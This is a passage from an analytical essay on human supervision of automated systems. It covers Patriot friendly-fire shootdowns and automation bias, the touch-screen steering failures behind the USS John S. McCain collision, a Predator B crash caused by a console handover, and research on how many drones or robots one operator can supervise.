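The Tornado had a faulty transponder, and a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Patriot's computer worked as designed when it labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, since the track met the programmed definition. The British inquiry said that definition should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew took the symbol to mean that a missile was coming, when it meant only that something had matched a broad description and had not answered a query.

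The false track in the F/A-18 case was a malfunction, if Hawley is right about it, but the launchers responded to the ready command as designed. In automatic mode, they were supposed to fire at a ballistic missile once they were ready. They would have fired just as early at a real missile, and the tactical director might have taken the result for a success. A misunderstanding of this kind can go unnoticed through any number of real attacks and be discovered only when the target is false.

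### Two of eleven engagements, or two in 41,000 sorties

Patriot crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Adding the two friendly aircraft shot down gives 11 engagements, 18% of them against friendly targets. Hawley and Scharre both use this count.

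Ding's count is three of 12, including an American F-16 whose pilot attacked a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* also reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked the fighter and that the pilot bombed the radar. The Defense Science Board likewise lists three friendly-fire incidents. But no Patriot crew fired a missile in the F-16 incident, so the correct figure for shots taken is two of 11, even though there were three incidents.

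The two shootdowns were rare relative to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the field had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake (41,000 × 60). Most batteries were out of range of most flights, but they could also observe the same aircraft many times, and the Defense Science Board thought the real number was in the millions. At one fatal error per million observations, 2.5 million observations would lead to two or three shootdowns on average.

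The 18% is so high partly because there were so few real targets. With only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, Patriot crews would have had to make such errors about 22 times less often to keep friendly aircraft to 1% of engagements. In a war with 200 incoming missiles, the same two errors would have been about 1% of engagements. The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for Iraq, where friendly sorties outnumbered missile engagements by more than 4,000 to one.

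### Hawley's argument about undertrained crews

Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. At that altitude, almost anything that met Safeguard's criteria was likely to be hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Its automatic mode also gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

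The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for step-by-step human control. In Hawley's view, the apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks, and he and two colleagues later published it as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Over the same period, Hawley says, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

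In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team concluded that automation bias had played a large part in the shootdowns, but traced it to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. Training had consisted largely of rote drills. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information had not reached the training courses. The Army's board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

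From this Hawley draws his best-known conclusion, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. The reasoning can be put as a simple formula. If the computer labels a fraction *e* of friendly tracks as threats, and the crew catch a fraction *c* of those errors, then the fraction of friendly tracks they fire on is

*e* × (1 − *c*)

A crew who catch nine errors in ten cut the risk by 90%. If they approve whatever the computer recommends, *c* is zero and the risk is *e*, the same as with no crew. Semi-automatic mode doesn't change this, because requiring someone to press a button doesn't ensure that they will ever refuse. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the false target.

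Two shootdowns cannot show that *c* was zero across the whole force, because crews may have rejected other false tracks without publicity. Hawley's phrase is best read as a description of how these crews worked, and it does not explain what determines *c*. Training is one influence, but a crew can only catch an error if they have some evidence of it.

### What the Army changed

The first change came from the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first. Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. Crews still need to act quickly. In June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot batteries defended Al-Udeid air base against Iranian ballistic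 missiles, according to *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (U.S. Central Command, 2025).

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a later change that dealt directly with the ready command. Some units had kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic engagements, so the Army added a control called Weapon Safe. With it, operators can keep the launchers ready but must explicitly consent to each engagement, which makes preparing to fire and deciding to fire separate actions again.

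To give crews more information, the Army also added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The decision to fire would then no longer depend on two people in a van. In a 2006 test of this arrangement and new software, Hawley's team still saw frequent simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and many of the same human errors as in Iraq.

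Training changed less. Instructors added scenarios based on the 2003 incidents and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported that, as of 2017, courses were not much longer and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. He estimated that basic competence took several years of full-time work. His team had demonstrated a more demanding programme with soldiers from a Patriot unit, with good results. The Army let units buy the additional training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which he considered more important.

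### Whether better training would have been enough

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to show how much depends on the organisation. The two systems offer similar levels of automation, from manual identification to launching without human input. The Army preferred automatic engagement and taught Patriot crews to trust the machine. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode, and warned them that equipment such as IFF might fail.

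The comparison shows that the Army had a choice, but not that the Navy's approach is safer, because it includes no error rates and the two services faced different threats with different numbers of people. Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as a failure of the Navy's approach, although they wrongly say that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian.

They also quote a 1991 Navy training manual that instructs sailors to send aircraft to inspect a contact that gives no IFF reply, and to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A Patriot crew trained to that standard would have been more suspicious of their IFF set but might still have fired at the Tornado.

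Better training would probably have had the best chance of preventing the loss of the F/A-18. A tactical director who had practised with launchers on standby and batteries in automatic mode might have remembered what "ready" would do. He would still have had to remember it within seconds, during what he believed was a missile attack, whereas Weapon Safe works even if the director forgets.

In the Tornado case, training on false alarms might have persuaded the Patriot crew to use more of their minute, and the label might then have changed. But all the evidence they had pointed to the same conclusion, and they had poor communications with anyone who knew better. The 2006 test shows little about what well-trained crews could do, because the test crews' preparation had gone badly. By 2017, Hawley had become less optimistic. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who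 supervise such a system, and he thought it unreasonable in many respects to expect them to do so reliably.

His team had also found that each design change created new training needs. Weapon Safe, for example, stops Patriot from firing until someone consents, but the operator still has to decide whether to consent, and a crew who see only a missile symbol and no IFF reply will probably do so.

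## USS John S. McCain: the steering controls and the 2017 collision

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain needed to know which of their own consoles was steering the ship, a much simpler task than identifying an approaching aircraft from incomplete evidence, as the crews of Vincennes, Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries had to do. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, in the busy shipping lanes off Singapore, the helmsman turned the wheel, saw no response and called out that he had lost steering. The sailor at the next console had control of the steering but did not know it. Three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call, the destroyer collided with a tanker, the Alnic MC, killing 10 sailors and injuring 48. Steering control was "available at all times", according to NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a news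 release from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

### The helm, the lee helm and backup manual mode

In 2016 technicians replaced McCain's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS), which the defence contractor Northrop Grumman had developed. It put radar, digital charts and ship control on touch screens, and the Navy expected it to let as few as three sailors navigate a destroyer from the bridge. At the helm station, one sailor could steer with a wheel and set the speed with sliders on the screen. A second station beside it, the lee helm, could take over the speed, the steering or both. In their 2019 investigation of the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, Miller, Rose and colleagues describe how these handovers worked.

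The ship has two propeller shafts, port (left) and starboard (right), which can turn at different speeds. A small checkbox on the screen linked the two throttles so that moving one slider also moved the other, which sailors call ganging. But to hand over speed control to another station, the crew had to transfer each shaft's control separately through a drop-down menu, then check that the throttles were still linked.

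In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moves between stations only after sailors at both have pressed a button to acknowledge the change. In backup manual mode, the software automatically offers steering to the other stations, and sailors at any of them can take it without the helmsman's agreement. This was meant to let sailors elsewhere in the ship take control if an attack destroyed the bridge and left nobody there to approve the transfer. But it also meant that one sailor could take the steering by accident while the bridge was intact.

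The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, preferred backup manual because he distrusted the rest of the system. It had raised alerts 63 times in August, about three a day, mostly about the steering, and the crew had quickly cleared most of them. His engineers had called the system "unstable" in March, but the Navy had waived the requirement to carry a specially trained technician, and the usual remedy was to reboot. Two other captains in Japan agreed with Sanchez that the automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. At about 4:35 on the morning of the collision, after another false alarm, he ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual.

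The IBNS had faults, although investigators found none in the steering on the morning of the collision. Its false alarms had led the captain to use the less protected mode, and had probably also made the crew more likely to believe that the steering had failed.

### From the captain's order to the collision

At 5:19 Sanchez noticed that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was having trouble steering and adjusting the speed at the same time. Bordeaux had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship by himself only six times. He was holding between one and four degrees of right rudder to counter the current, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. Sanchez ordered the crew to split the work, with Bordeaux steering and Dontrius Mitchell controlling the speed from the lee helm. The crew had not discussed this split beforehand, and Bordeaux could remember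 doing it only once or twice.

Their supervisor, Anthony Gillilan, used the menu on Bordeaux's screen to pass control of the port shaft to Mitchell. At about the same time, steering control also moved to Mitchell's station. The safety board concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken it unintentionally. All three men denied touching a control that could have transferred it, and the Navy never established exactly what happened. Each screen named the station in control, but in a small box of green text only a little larger than ordinary word-processor type. Neither Bordeaux nor Mitchell noticed the change. Bordeaux believed he still had the steering and that it had failed, while Mitchell believed he was taking over only the speed.

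ProPublica later built a 3D replica of the two stations from manuals, photographs and interviews. *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that the replica showed how easily a sailor could miss which station was steering or whether the shafts were linked. The replica is approximate because the hardware and software varied between ships.

*The Blame Root Cause* (Paradies, 2019), a safety consultant's summary of the board's report, explains that the transfer also moved the rudder to the centre. Without the few degrees of right rudder that Bordeaux had been holding, wind and current began to turn the ship slowly to port. Sanchez stared at an indicator that correctly showed the rudder at zero and could not understand why his ship was turning. His second in command remembered wondering the same thing. They had just heard a report of a steering failure, and the reading was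 consistent with one.

Bordeaux called out the loss of steering at 5:20:39. The first step in the emergency procedure was to press the emergency override, a big red button that brings steering to the station where someone presses it. Pressing it at the helm would have given Bordeaux back control of the rudder. But he and other enlisted sailors thought it sent control to the aft steering station at the rear of the ship. The officer of the deck, who was running the watch, thought it only selected manual mode. Since the helm was already in manual, she believed the crew had completed that step, and they moved on to the next steps. The board concluded that pressing the button at this point would probably have prevented the collision, according to PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, which reprints its findings.

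Meanwhile, an order to announce the emergency over the intercom had interrupted Gillilan before he could pass the starboard shaft to the lee helm. Mitchell saw that the lee helm had only one shaft and completed the transfer on Bordeaux's screen, although Bordeaux remembered doing it. The throttles came unlinked during the handover. Mitchell recalled ticking the box to relink them, but the Navy and the safety board found that they had stayed unlinked.

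When an officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, Mitchell pulled back the port throttle and thought he had slowed both shafts. This was a mode error, because the same movement would have slowed both if the throttles had been linked. The starboard propeller kept turning fast enough for about 20 knots, and the uneven thrust swung the ship harder to port. The ship's course changed by more than 45 degrees in the next 79 seconds. Nobody else on the bridge was checking how Mitchell had carried out the order.

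Sanchez and his officers were still trying to repair the steering. One of them ordered the aft station to take over, and at 5:23:01 a sailor there pressed the red button. For the first time in two minutes and 22 seconds, someone knew they had control of the steering. But the aft helmsman did not know that the station's rudder setting was already 33 degrees to the left, and the rudder swung that way. Seconds later a sailor on the bridge pressed the red button there, believing this would help send control aft, but it brought the steering back to the bridge.

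The aft station regained control at 5:23:27. Miller and colleagues say the sailors there then tried to turn right, whereas Paradies says Bordeaux put the rudder hard right on the captain's order. In both accounts the correction came too late. The Alnic MC struck the destroyer's port side at 5:23:58 and tore into two sleeping compartments. The lower one flooded in under a minute, and only two of the 12 sailors in it escaped.

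Time was short in a different way than it had been for the Patriot crews. Two minutes was ample for a sailor who understood the red button to press it, but too little for the crew to work out why the ship was turning with its rudder centred, because they were looking for a broken part and the cause was two small settings.

### How the investigators explained it

The US Navy's first account, *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (1 November 2017), attributes the McCain collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It also lists poor knowledge of the ship control console as a major contributing factor, and acknowledges that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use it in a steering emergency. This is hard to reconcile with a charge of complacency, because an organisation that puts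 an untrained team on the bridge has probably failed as well.

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* reversed the emphasis, giving the probable cause as "a lack of effective operational oversight of the destroyer by the US Navy", which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The safety board listed three contributing factors: the bridge team's loss of situation awareness, its failure to follow the procedure for lost steering, and the use of backup manual mode. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) interpreted this as blaming the Navy as an institution for sending out an exhausted and poorly trained crew.

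The board did not include the design of the touch screens in that statement of cause, but in a separate finding, reprinted by PassageMaker, it said the design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". The board also found that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations. It also cited fatigue, especially the lee helmsman's.

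Putting training ahead of design is defensible, because a single correct button press would probably have prevented the collision. This also counts against ProPublica's suggestion that no amount of training might have been adequate. Still, a system is hard to teach when its manuals do not fully explain it. The Navy's manual did not fully describe how to split steering and speed between stations in backup mode, and it did not mention the checkbox for linking the shafts. McCain's copy was also three years out of date. Jeffery Butler, the chief petty officer responsible for training the sailors, had received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction.

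Experience on other ships did not help much either. Mitchell and Gillilan had come from the cruiser USS Antietam, which did not have the IBNS. Butler had cleared them to stand watch without full training because of their earlier qualifications. The Naval Safety Command now uses the case to warn that a sailor who qualifies on one version of a console may not be able to operate another safely.

The crew also made mistakes that had little to do with the console. They became so absorbed in the steering that they lost track of the ships around them. They did not warn nearby vessels by radio, as the captain's standing orders required, or sound the five short blasts that signal a risk of collision. Singapore's transport ministry found a "series of missteps" aboard the destroyer and criticised the tanker's crew for doing too little, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to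 collision*. But the American board thought the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time, partly because McCain's crew had not told him that anything was wrong.

The Navy became more critical of the equipment, though not consistently. In a wider review in late 2017, it acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in how the IBNS shifted steering and thrust, and criticised designers for adding automation to save money without considering its effect on operators. In 2019 a Navy spokesman still rejected the claim that the system had played a major role. He told Miller and colleagues that there was no single cause and cited complacency, indifference and overconfidence among other human failings. Yet the Naval Safety Command's account lists the design of the IBNS among the failures.

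### Who took the blame

The Navy removed Sanchez and his second in command from their posts. It charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped that charge just before his trial, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. He received a letter of reprimand and forfeited $6,000. Butler pleaded guilty to the same offence. He lost a rank, and with it about $200,000 in retirement pay. Bordeaux lost rank and pay too. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or deploying the navigation system. The Navy chose Northrop Grumman to install the improved version.

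The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator nearest the accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its designers. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on physical controls, discusses the McCain collision and cites Elish's idea. In the paper's summary of that idea, automation often shifts responsibility to operators only at the moment of failure, without giving them the tools to intervene effectively.

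Butler was charged partly with failing to "gain a proper understanding" of the IBNS, while Navy engineers were still working out how best to operate it. The engineers then sent instructions to every destroyer, warning that the bridge documents lacked clear procedures for transferring steering and thrust. They also told captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system. Sanchez had given that order minutes before the collision. The safety board criticised him for changing the controls so close to other ships, which is a fair objection to the timing of his order but not to splitting the controls.

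Other parts of the case fit less well. The Navy also held people beyond the bridge responsible, firing or forcing out five senior commanders above Sanchez, including four admirals. Sanchez himself had delayed bringing in the larger, more specialised watch team that Navy policy required for the approach, so that his sailors could have another hour of sleep. His navigator, operations officer and second in command had told him it was needed.

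The stronger counter-argument is that the Navy controlled training and procedure. Other destroyers had sailed with the IBNS since 2011 without a major accident. With the equipment it had, the Navy could have written a page on transferring control, drilled crews in using the red button and kept ships out of backup manual mode in traffic. On this view, blaming the touch screen lets the Navy excuse its own failure to prepare sailors for a system it had chosen.

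That argument is persuasive about the Navy, but it does little to justify punishing Bordeaux. As a junior sailor, he could not rewrite the manual, lengthen his own training or choose the steering mode. Elish's idea is about who absorbs the blame, so it applies whether the failure higher up was in the design office or the training command. Sanchez and Butler had more authority than Bordeaux and bear some responsibility, but neither could have trained the crew in procedures that the Navy had not written.

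### Physical throttles and the touch-screen debate

After the collision, the Navy surveyed sailors about the controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programmes, said in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) that the most common request was for throttles they could use. He called the destroyers' helm control system "overly complex" and an example of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". He also said that no particular Navy specification governed bridge design, so shipbuilders had considerable freedom. According to *Machine Failing*, operators elsewhere told the Navy's investigators that they had already been regularly disabling the touch screen to prevent accidental rudder changes.

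Physical throttles would probably have made Mitchell's mistake easier to catch. With two levers side by side, he could have felt that only one had moved, and Gillilan could have seen the gap from where he stood. Physical controls would not have fixed the steering problem, because Bordeaux already had a physical wheel, which turned normally while another station controlled the rudder. A familiar physical control can be more misleading than a screen if nothing about it changes when it stops working.

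Goedicke and colleagues try to solve this with what they call physically stateful interfaces, which are buttons, switches and knobs that the machine can also move, so that their position always matches its state. Sound engineers already use something similar on mixing desks, where motors slide the volume controls to their current settings. Some of the proposed controls would resist a user's hand when an action was unsafe. A ship's wheel built on the same principle might stiffen when another station took over the steering, so Bordeaux would have felt the transfer. The idea is still mainly a design concept with some early prototypes, and the paper does not show that it prevents accidents.

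A simpler change is to make control harder to take by mistake. NTSB's *Collision between Offshore Supply Vessel Jack Edwards and Cargo Vessel Julie C* describes a ship on which an operator takes control at a console by pressing its takeover button twice. A separate emergency button needs only one press but has a protective cover. With this design, a sailor can still take control alone if the other console is out of action, as McCain's backup mode was meant to allow, but is less likely to do so by accident. Intended transfers can also fail. Professional Mariner's *Safety alert* describes a New York ferry that struck a pier after its captain tried to move propulsion control to another bridge station and the transfer failed.

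Other industries have restricted touch screens without abandoning them. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has announced that a car must have physical controls for selected essential functions to earn its top rating, as Goedicke and colleagues note. The US Federal Aviation Administration is updating its 2011 guidance on cockpit controls. The draft, *Controls for Flightdeck Systems*, covers touch screens and speech recognition but not primary flight controls. AVweb's *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* (2026) reports that the approach is largely unchanged and that the revision mainly adds detail on newer methods such as multi-touch gestures. On a ship, a menu is a poor place for a control that the crew may need to find in the dark during a turn, though it may be adequate for a setting they change once a voyage.

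In August 2019 the Navy said it would fit physical throttles to all destroyers of McCain's class that had the touch-screen version. It scheduled the first installation for the summer of 2020, after testing. By the end of 2019 it planned to refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years, finishing around the end of 2026, and to build new ones with the same throttles and simpler touch screens. These were targets, and they do not show how many ships have the new controls today. Destroyers still waiting for them are protected mainly by procedures. Since late 2018 captains have had to certify that their crews can transfer control between stations, and the safety board has recommended that the ships stay in computer-assisted steering except in an emergency.

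## Drone control stations and operators with many vehicles

In April 2006 a pilot in Arizona moved control of a Predator B drone from one console to another, and the transfer shut off its engine. Like the crew of USS John S. McCain 11 years later, he lost control of a working vehicle during a handover between two stations. US Customs and Border Protection flew the propeller-driven drone, which had a 66-foot wingspan, along the Mexican border. It glided into a hillside near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

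### The lever that stopped the engine

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from one, while a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, he could fly from the camera operator's. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that one control, the condition lever, had a different function depending on what the console was doing:

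| Position of the lever | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine runs | Iris opens wider |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Iris stays locked |
| Back | Engine off, propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Iris closes |

Camera operators normally left the lever in the middle.

Shortly after the pilot began his second shift at 3 a.m., a screen on his console went blank, then came back with frozen data. He asked the agent to give up the other seat. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), he checked two settings there but did not use the checklist, which required matching the levers on the two consoles before the transfer. He later said he had been in a hurry. At 3:32:57 he transferred control with the lever still in the middle, and the fuel valve closed.

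An engine warning appeared on the console's lower display four seconds later. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. On his usual console, the upper display would have shown the engine readings in red. Crews did not normally show these readings on the camera console because camera operators did not need them. The lower display mixed the engine warning with several others without ordering them by urgency. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant that the satellite link had dropped.

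The pilot decided that the second console had frozen too. He and the technician shut off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would follow its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a preset route until the crew regained contact. Without engine power, it could not climb. To save its battery, it had switched off its satellite link, the backup means of control, and the transponder that showed air traffic controllers where it was. It soon sank below the transmitter's line of sight. The pilot's instructor then arrived from another building and saw that the console's controls were in the wrong positions, but by then nobody could send commands to the aircraft.

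The second console had been working all along. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. With the lever forward, the engine would normally have restarted automatically. He had some time, because the station received data for another two minutes and six seconds after the transfer, but nothing in front of him made the cause obvious.

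### Why identical levers invite the mistake

Identical consoles are useful because one can replace the other, and a pilot who moves between them finds every lever in the same place. But this familiarity misleads the pilot if a lever's function changes. At Nogales, the lever position that was safest for the camera was also the command to stop the engine.

This was an unusual mode error because nobody moved the lever when it happened. The camera operator had left it in the right position for the camera, and the transfer turned that position into an engine command. Because the pilot's mistake was leaving out a step, he had no movement to reconsider, whereas a pilot who pulls the wrong lever may connect that movement with what happens next.

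Most of his Predator experience was on the Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match. He had 519 hours on that model and only 27 on the Predator B. The NTSB found that he had not completed the training modules on handovers. Customs and Border Protection had given him only verbal approval to fly, on the condition that an instructor was in the ground station. On the night of the crash, the instructor was not there, and the pilot called by mobile phone.

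The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. It listed the repeated console lockups, inadequate maintenance and weak oversight as factors. The lockups were a malfunction. The station's log recorded 16 in about four and a half months, and later tests could not reproduce them. Skipping the checklist was a serious human error, but the lever and the fuel valve worked as designed, and other crews could make the same mistake. In July 2004 a Coast Guard crew had switched positions while flying a very similar drone and cut off its fuel, though they managed to restart the engine.

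After the Nogales crash, designers proposed blocking a transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. When the NTSB wrote to Customs and Border Protection in October 2007, it could not judge the change because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. In principle, this is a better safeguard than a checklist, which the pilot must remember to use in a rare emergency. It would still need careful design, because crews transfer control when a console has failed, and a frozen console may be unable to transmit its lever positions.

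Another pilot stopped a drone's engine by accident in August 2006. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*, a contractor at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada pressed the wrong switch while trying to retract the landing gear of an older Predator. The aircraft crashed, causing about $1.4 million of damage. A cover over the engine switch might have prevented this accident but not the one at Nogales, where the pilot never touched the lever.

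### Fan-out and the 70% limit

On the night of the Nogales crash, four people were on duty in the ground station to fly one aircraft. The Pentagon's plans at the time called for the opposite ratio, with one operator controlling several vehicles. To estimate how many a person could manage, robotics researchers had developed a measure called fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. The formula is:

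fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to six others for 20 seconds each. The fan-out is therefore 120/20 + 1, or seven.

That result assumes that the operator is busy all the time (100% utilisation), since each of the seven drones takes up 20 of every 140 seconds. It also assumes that each drone needs help at exactly the moment the operator becomes free. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation. Five drones would take up 71% of the operator's time, so a planner who wanted to stay below 70% would assign four.

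The 70% figure is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a threshold. In the simple queue model used earlier, the average wait rises from 2.3 times the length of a task at 70% utilisation to four times at 80%, with no sudden jump at 70%. Utilisation also does not measure what kind of work fills the time. An operator who spends 60% of an hour on complicated new routes may struggle more than one who spends 75% of it on simple confirmations.

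Cummings and Mitchell revised the formula to include the time a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds on average, the fan-out falls to 120/40 + 1, or four. An operator who turns to a drone also needs time to work out what it is doing, which the researchers count as part of the interaction. If this adds 20 seconds to each interaction and there are no other waits, the fan-out is again four.

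### What operators failed to notice

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people, mostly officers and officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones followed planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when targets or threats changed. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

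The researchers compared four interfaces, with three people using each. One showed the schedule as a table of times, and another as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods ahead and advice on how to avoid them. With these three, the operator had to command the system to arm and fire. The fourth, a supervised autonomous system, armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

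Most of the waiting time (63% in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones) occurred because operators had not noticed a problem. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a danger area. The researchers inferred a lapse when a drone needed help and the operator was not doing anything. Operators may have been thinking for some of that time, so the true share could be lower.

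In the busy sessions, operators did worst with the interface that gave advice. They became so absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods that they neglected the drones that needed them at the time. Each recommendation solved a local conflict but sometimes created another. A better algorithm might reduce that problem, but the risk of neglect would remain, because operators considering advice about the next ten minutes have less attention for what is happening now.

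Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the interface. The reduction was smallest with the system that fired by itself, whose users had less to do but still missed unexpected events. Only three people used each interface, so the ranking of the four interfaces is weak evidence, and the researchers warned against generalising from so few. The estimates also rely on waits measured with four drones, which would probably change with the number of drones. Cummings and Mitchell therefore present the revised formula as a way to set an upper limit, not to predict an exact number.

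Cummings had tested larger numbers in an earlier simulation, in which 42 US Navy personnel monitored missiles in flight and sent them to new targets. Each person handled eight, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16 missiles, situation awareness and all three measures of performance were significantly worse. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar decline with 17 aircraft.

People could supervise a dozen missiles, but four drones were enough to cause serious delays. The missile operators mainly had to choose new targets, while the drone operators also changed routes, kept to deadlines, scheduled damage checks and, with most of the interfaces, armed and fired weapons. More work per vehicle means a longer interaction time and a lower fan-out, so a limit on the number of vehicles applies only to the task and interface with which it was measured.

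### One commander and about a hundred robots

In November 2021, single operators commanded swarms several times larger at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. The trials were the last in OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to develop swarms for fighting in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes emphatically that one person can.

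The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the robots moving through it. Small drones and wheeled robots searched buildings for markers that stood for enemies, bombs and intelligence. Some markers could disable a robot that came too close. On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, one commander had 91 real robots available and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. The team later added 30 simulated robots, and the commander used 103 different robots.

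Every five seconds, a computer estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. Across all shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, showed overload. During the visitors' 35 minutes, the share was 16%. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the radio network kept failing.

These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. They were estimated from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload the researchers used a fixed average from a model of a person supervising one simulated aircraft. They expected vision to be one of the main demands on a swarm commander, so the average could have hidden overload where it was most likely. Stress probably made some estimates too high, because it raises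 the heart rate, which the computer could count as physical effort.

The commanders could have been busy nearly all the time without crossing the overload threshold, so the 3% overload figure does not contradict the evidence for a 70% limit on utilisation. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but the trials did not compare their performance with that of someone commanding 20 or 50 robots.

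The trials had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system. They had been with the project for four years and used the interface for several hours a week. In the largest deployment, with 140 real robots in the launch area, they shared the work. The trials therefore show that experts could command the swarm under difficult field conditions. They do not show that the system is operable, which would require that ordinary users could command it after training.

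### What accounts for the difference

The commanders mostly gave orders such as "surveil this building" instead of supervising a hundred vehicles individually. Software chose suitable robots nearby, planned their routes and tried to clear any blockages. Drones returned by themselves when they had finished, and the opening moves came from a plan written before the mission. If each drone in the earlier example were replaced by a group of ten robots that together needed the same 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out would still be seven, but it would cover 70 robots.

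The commanders' accounts support this explanation. Both said that choosing individual robots added to their workload, and one called it "not only tedious, but error prone". During one early shift, the software could assign real drones to jobs meant for simulated ones. Although the swarm had not grown, the commander could no longer treat it as a few groups. He had to pick out the simulated drones one at a time, knowing that a mistake could endanger staff near the launch area. He felt "red lined", or pushed to his limit, when he had to keep working this way.

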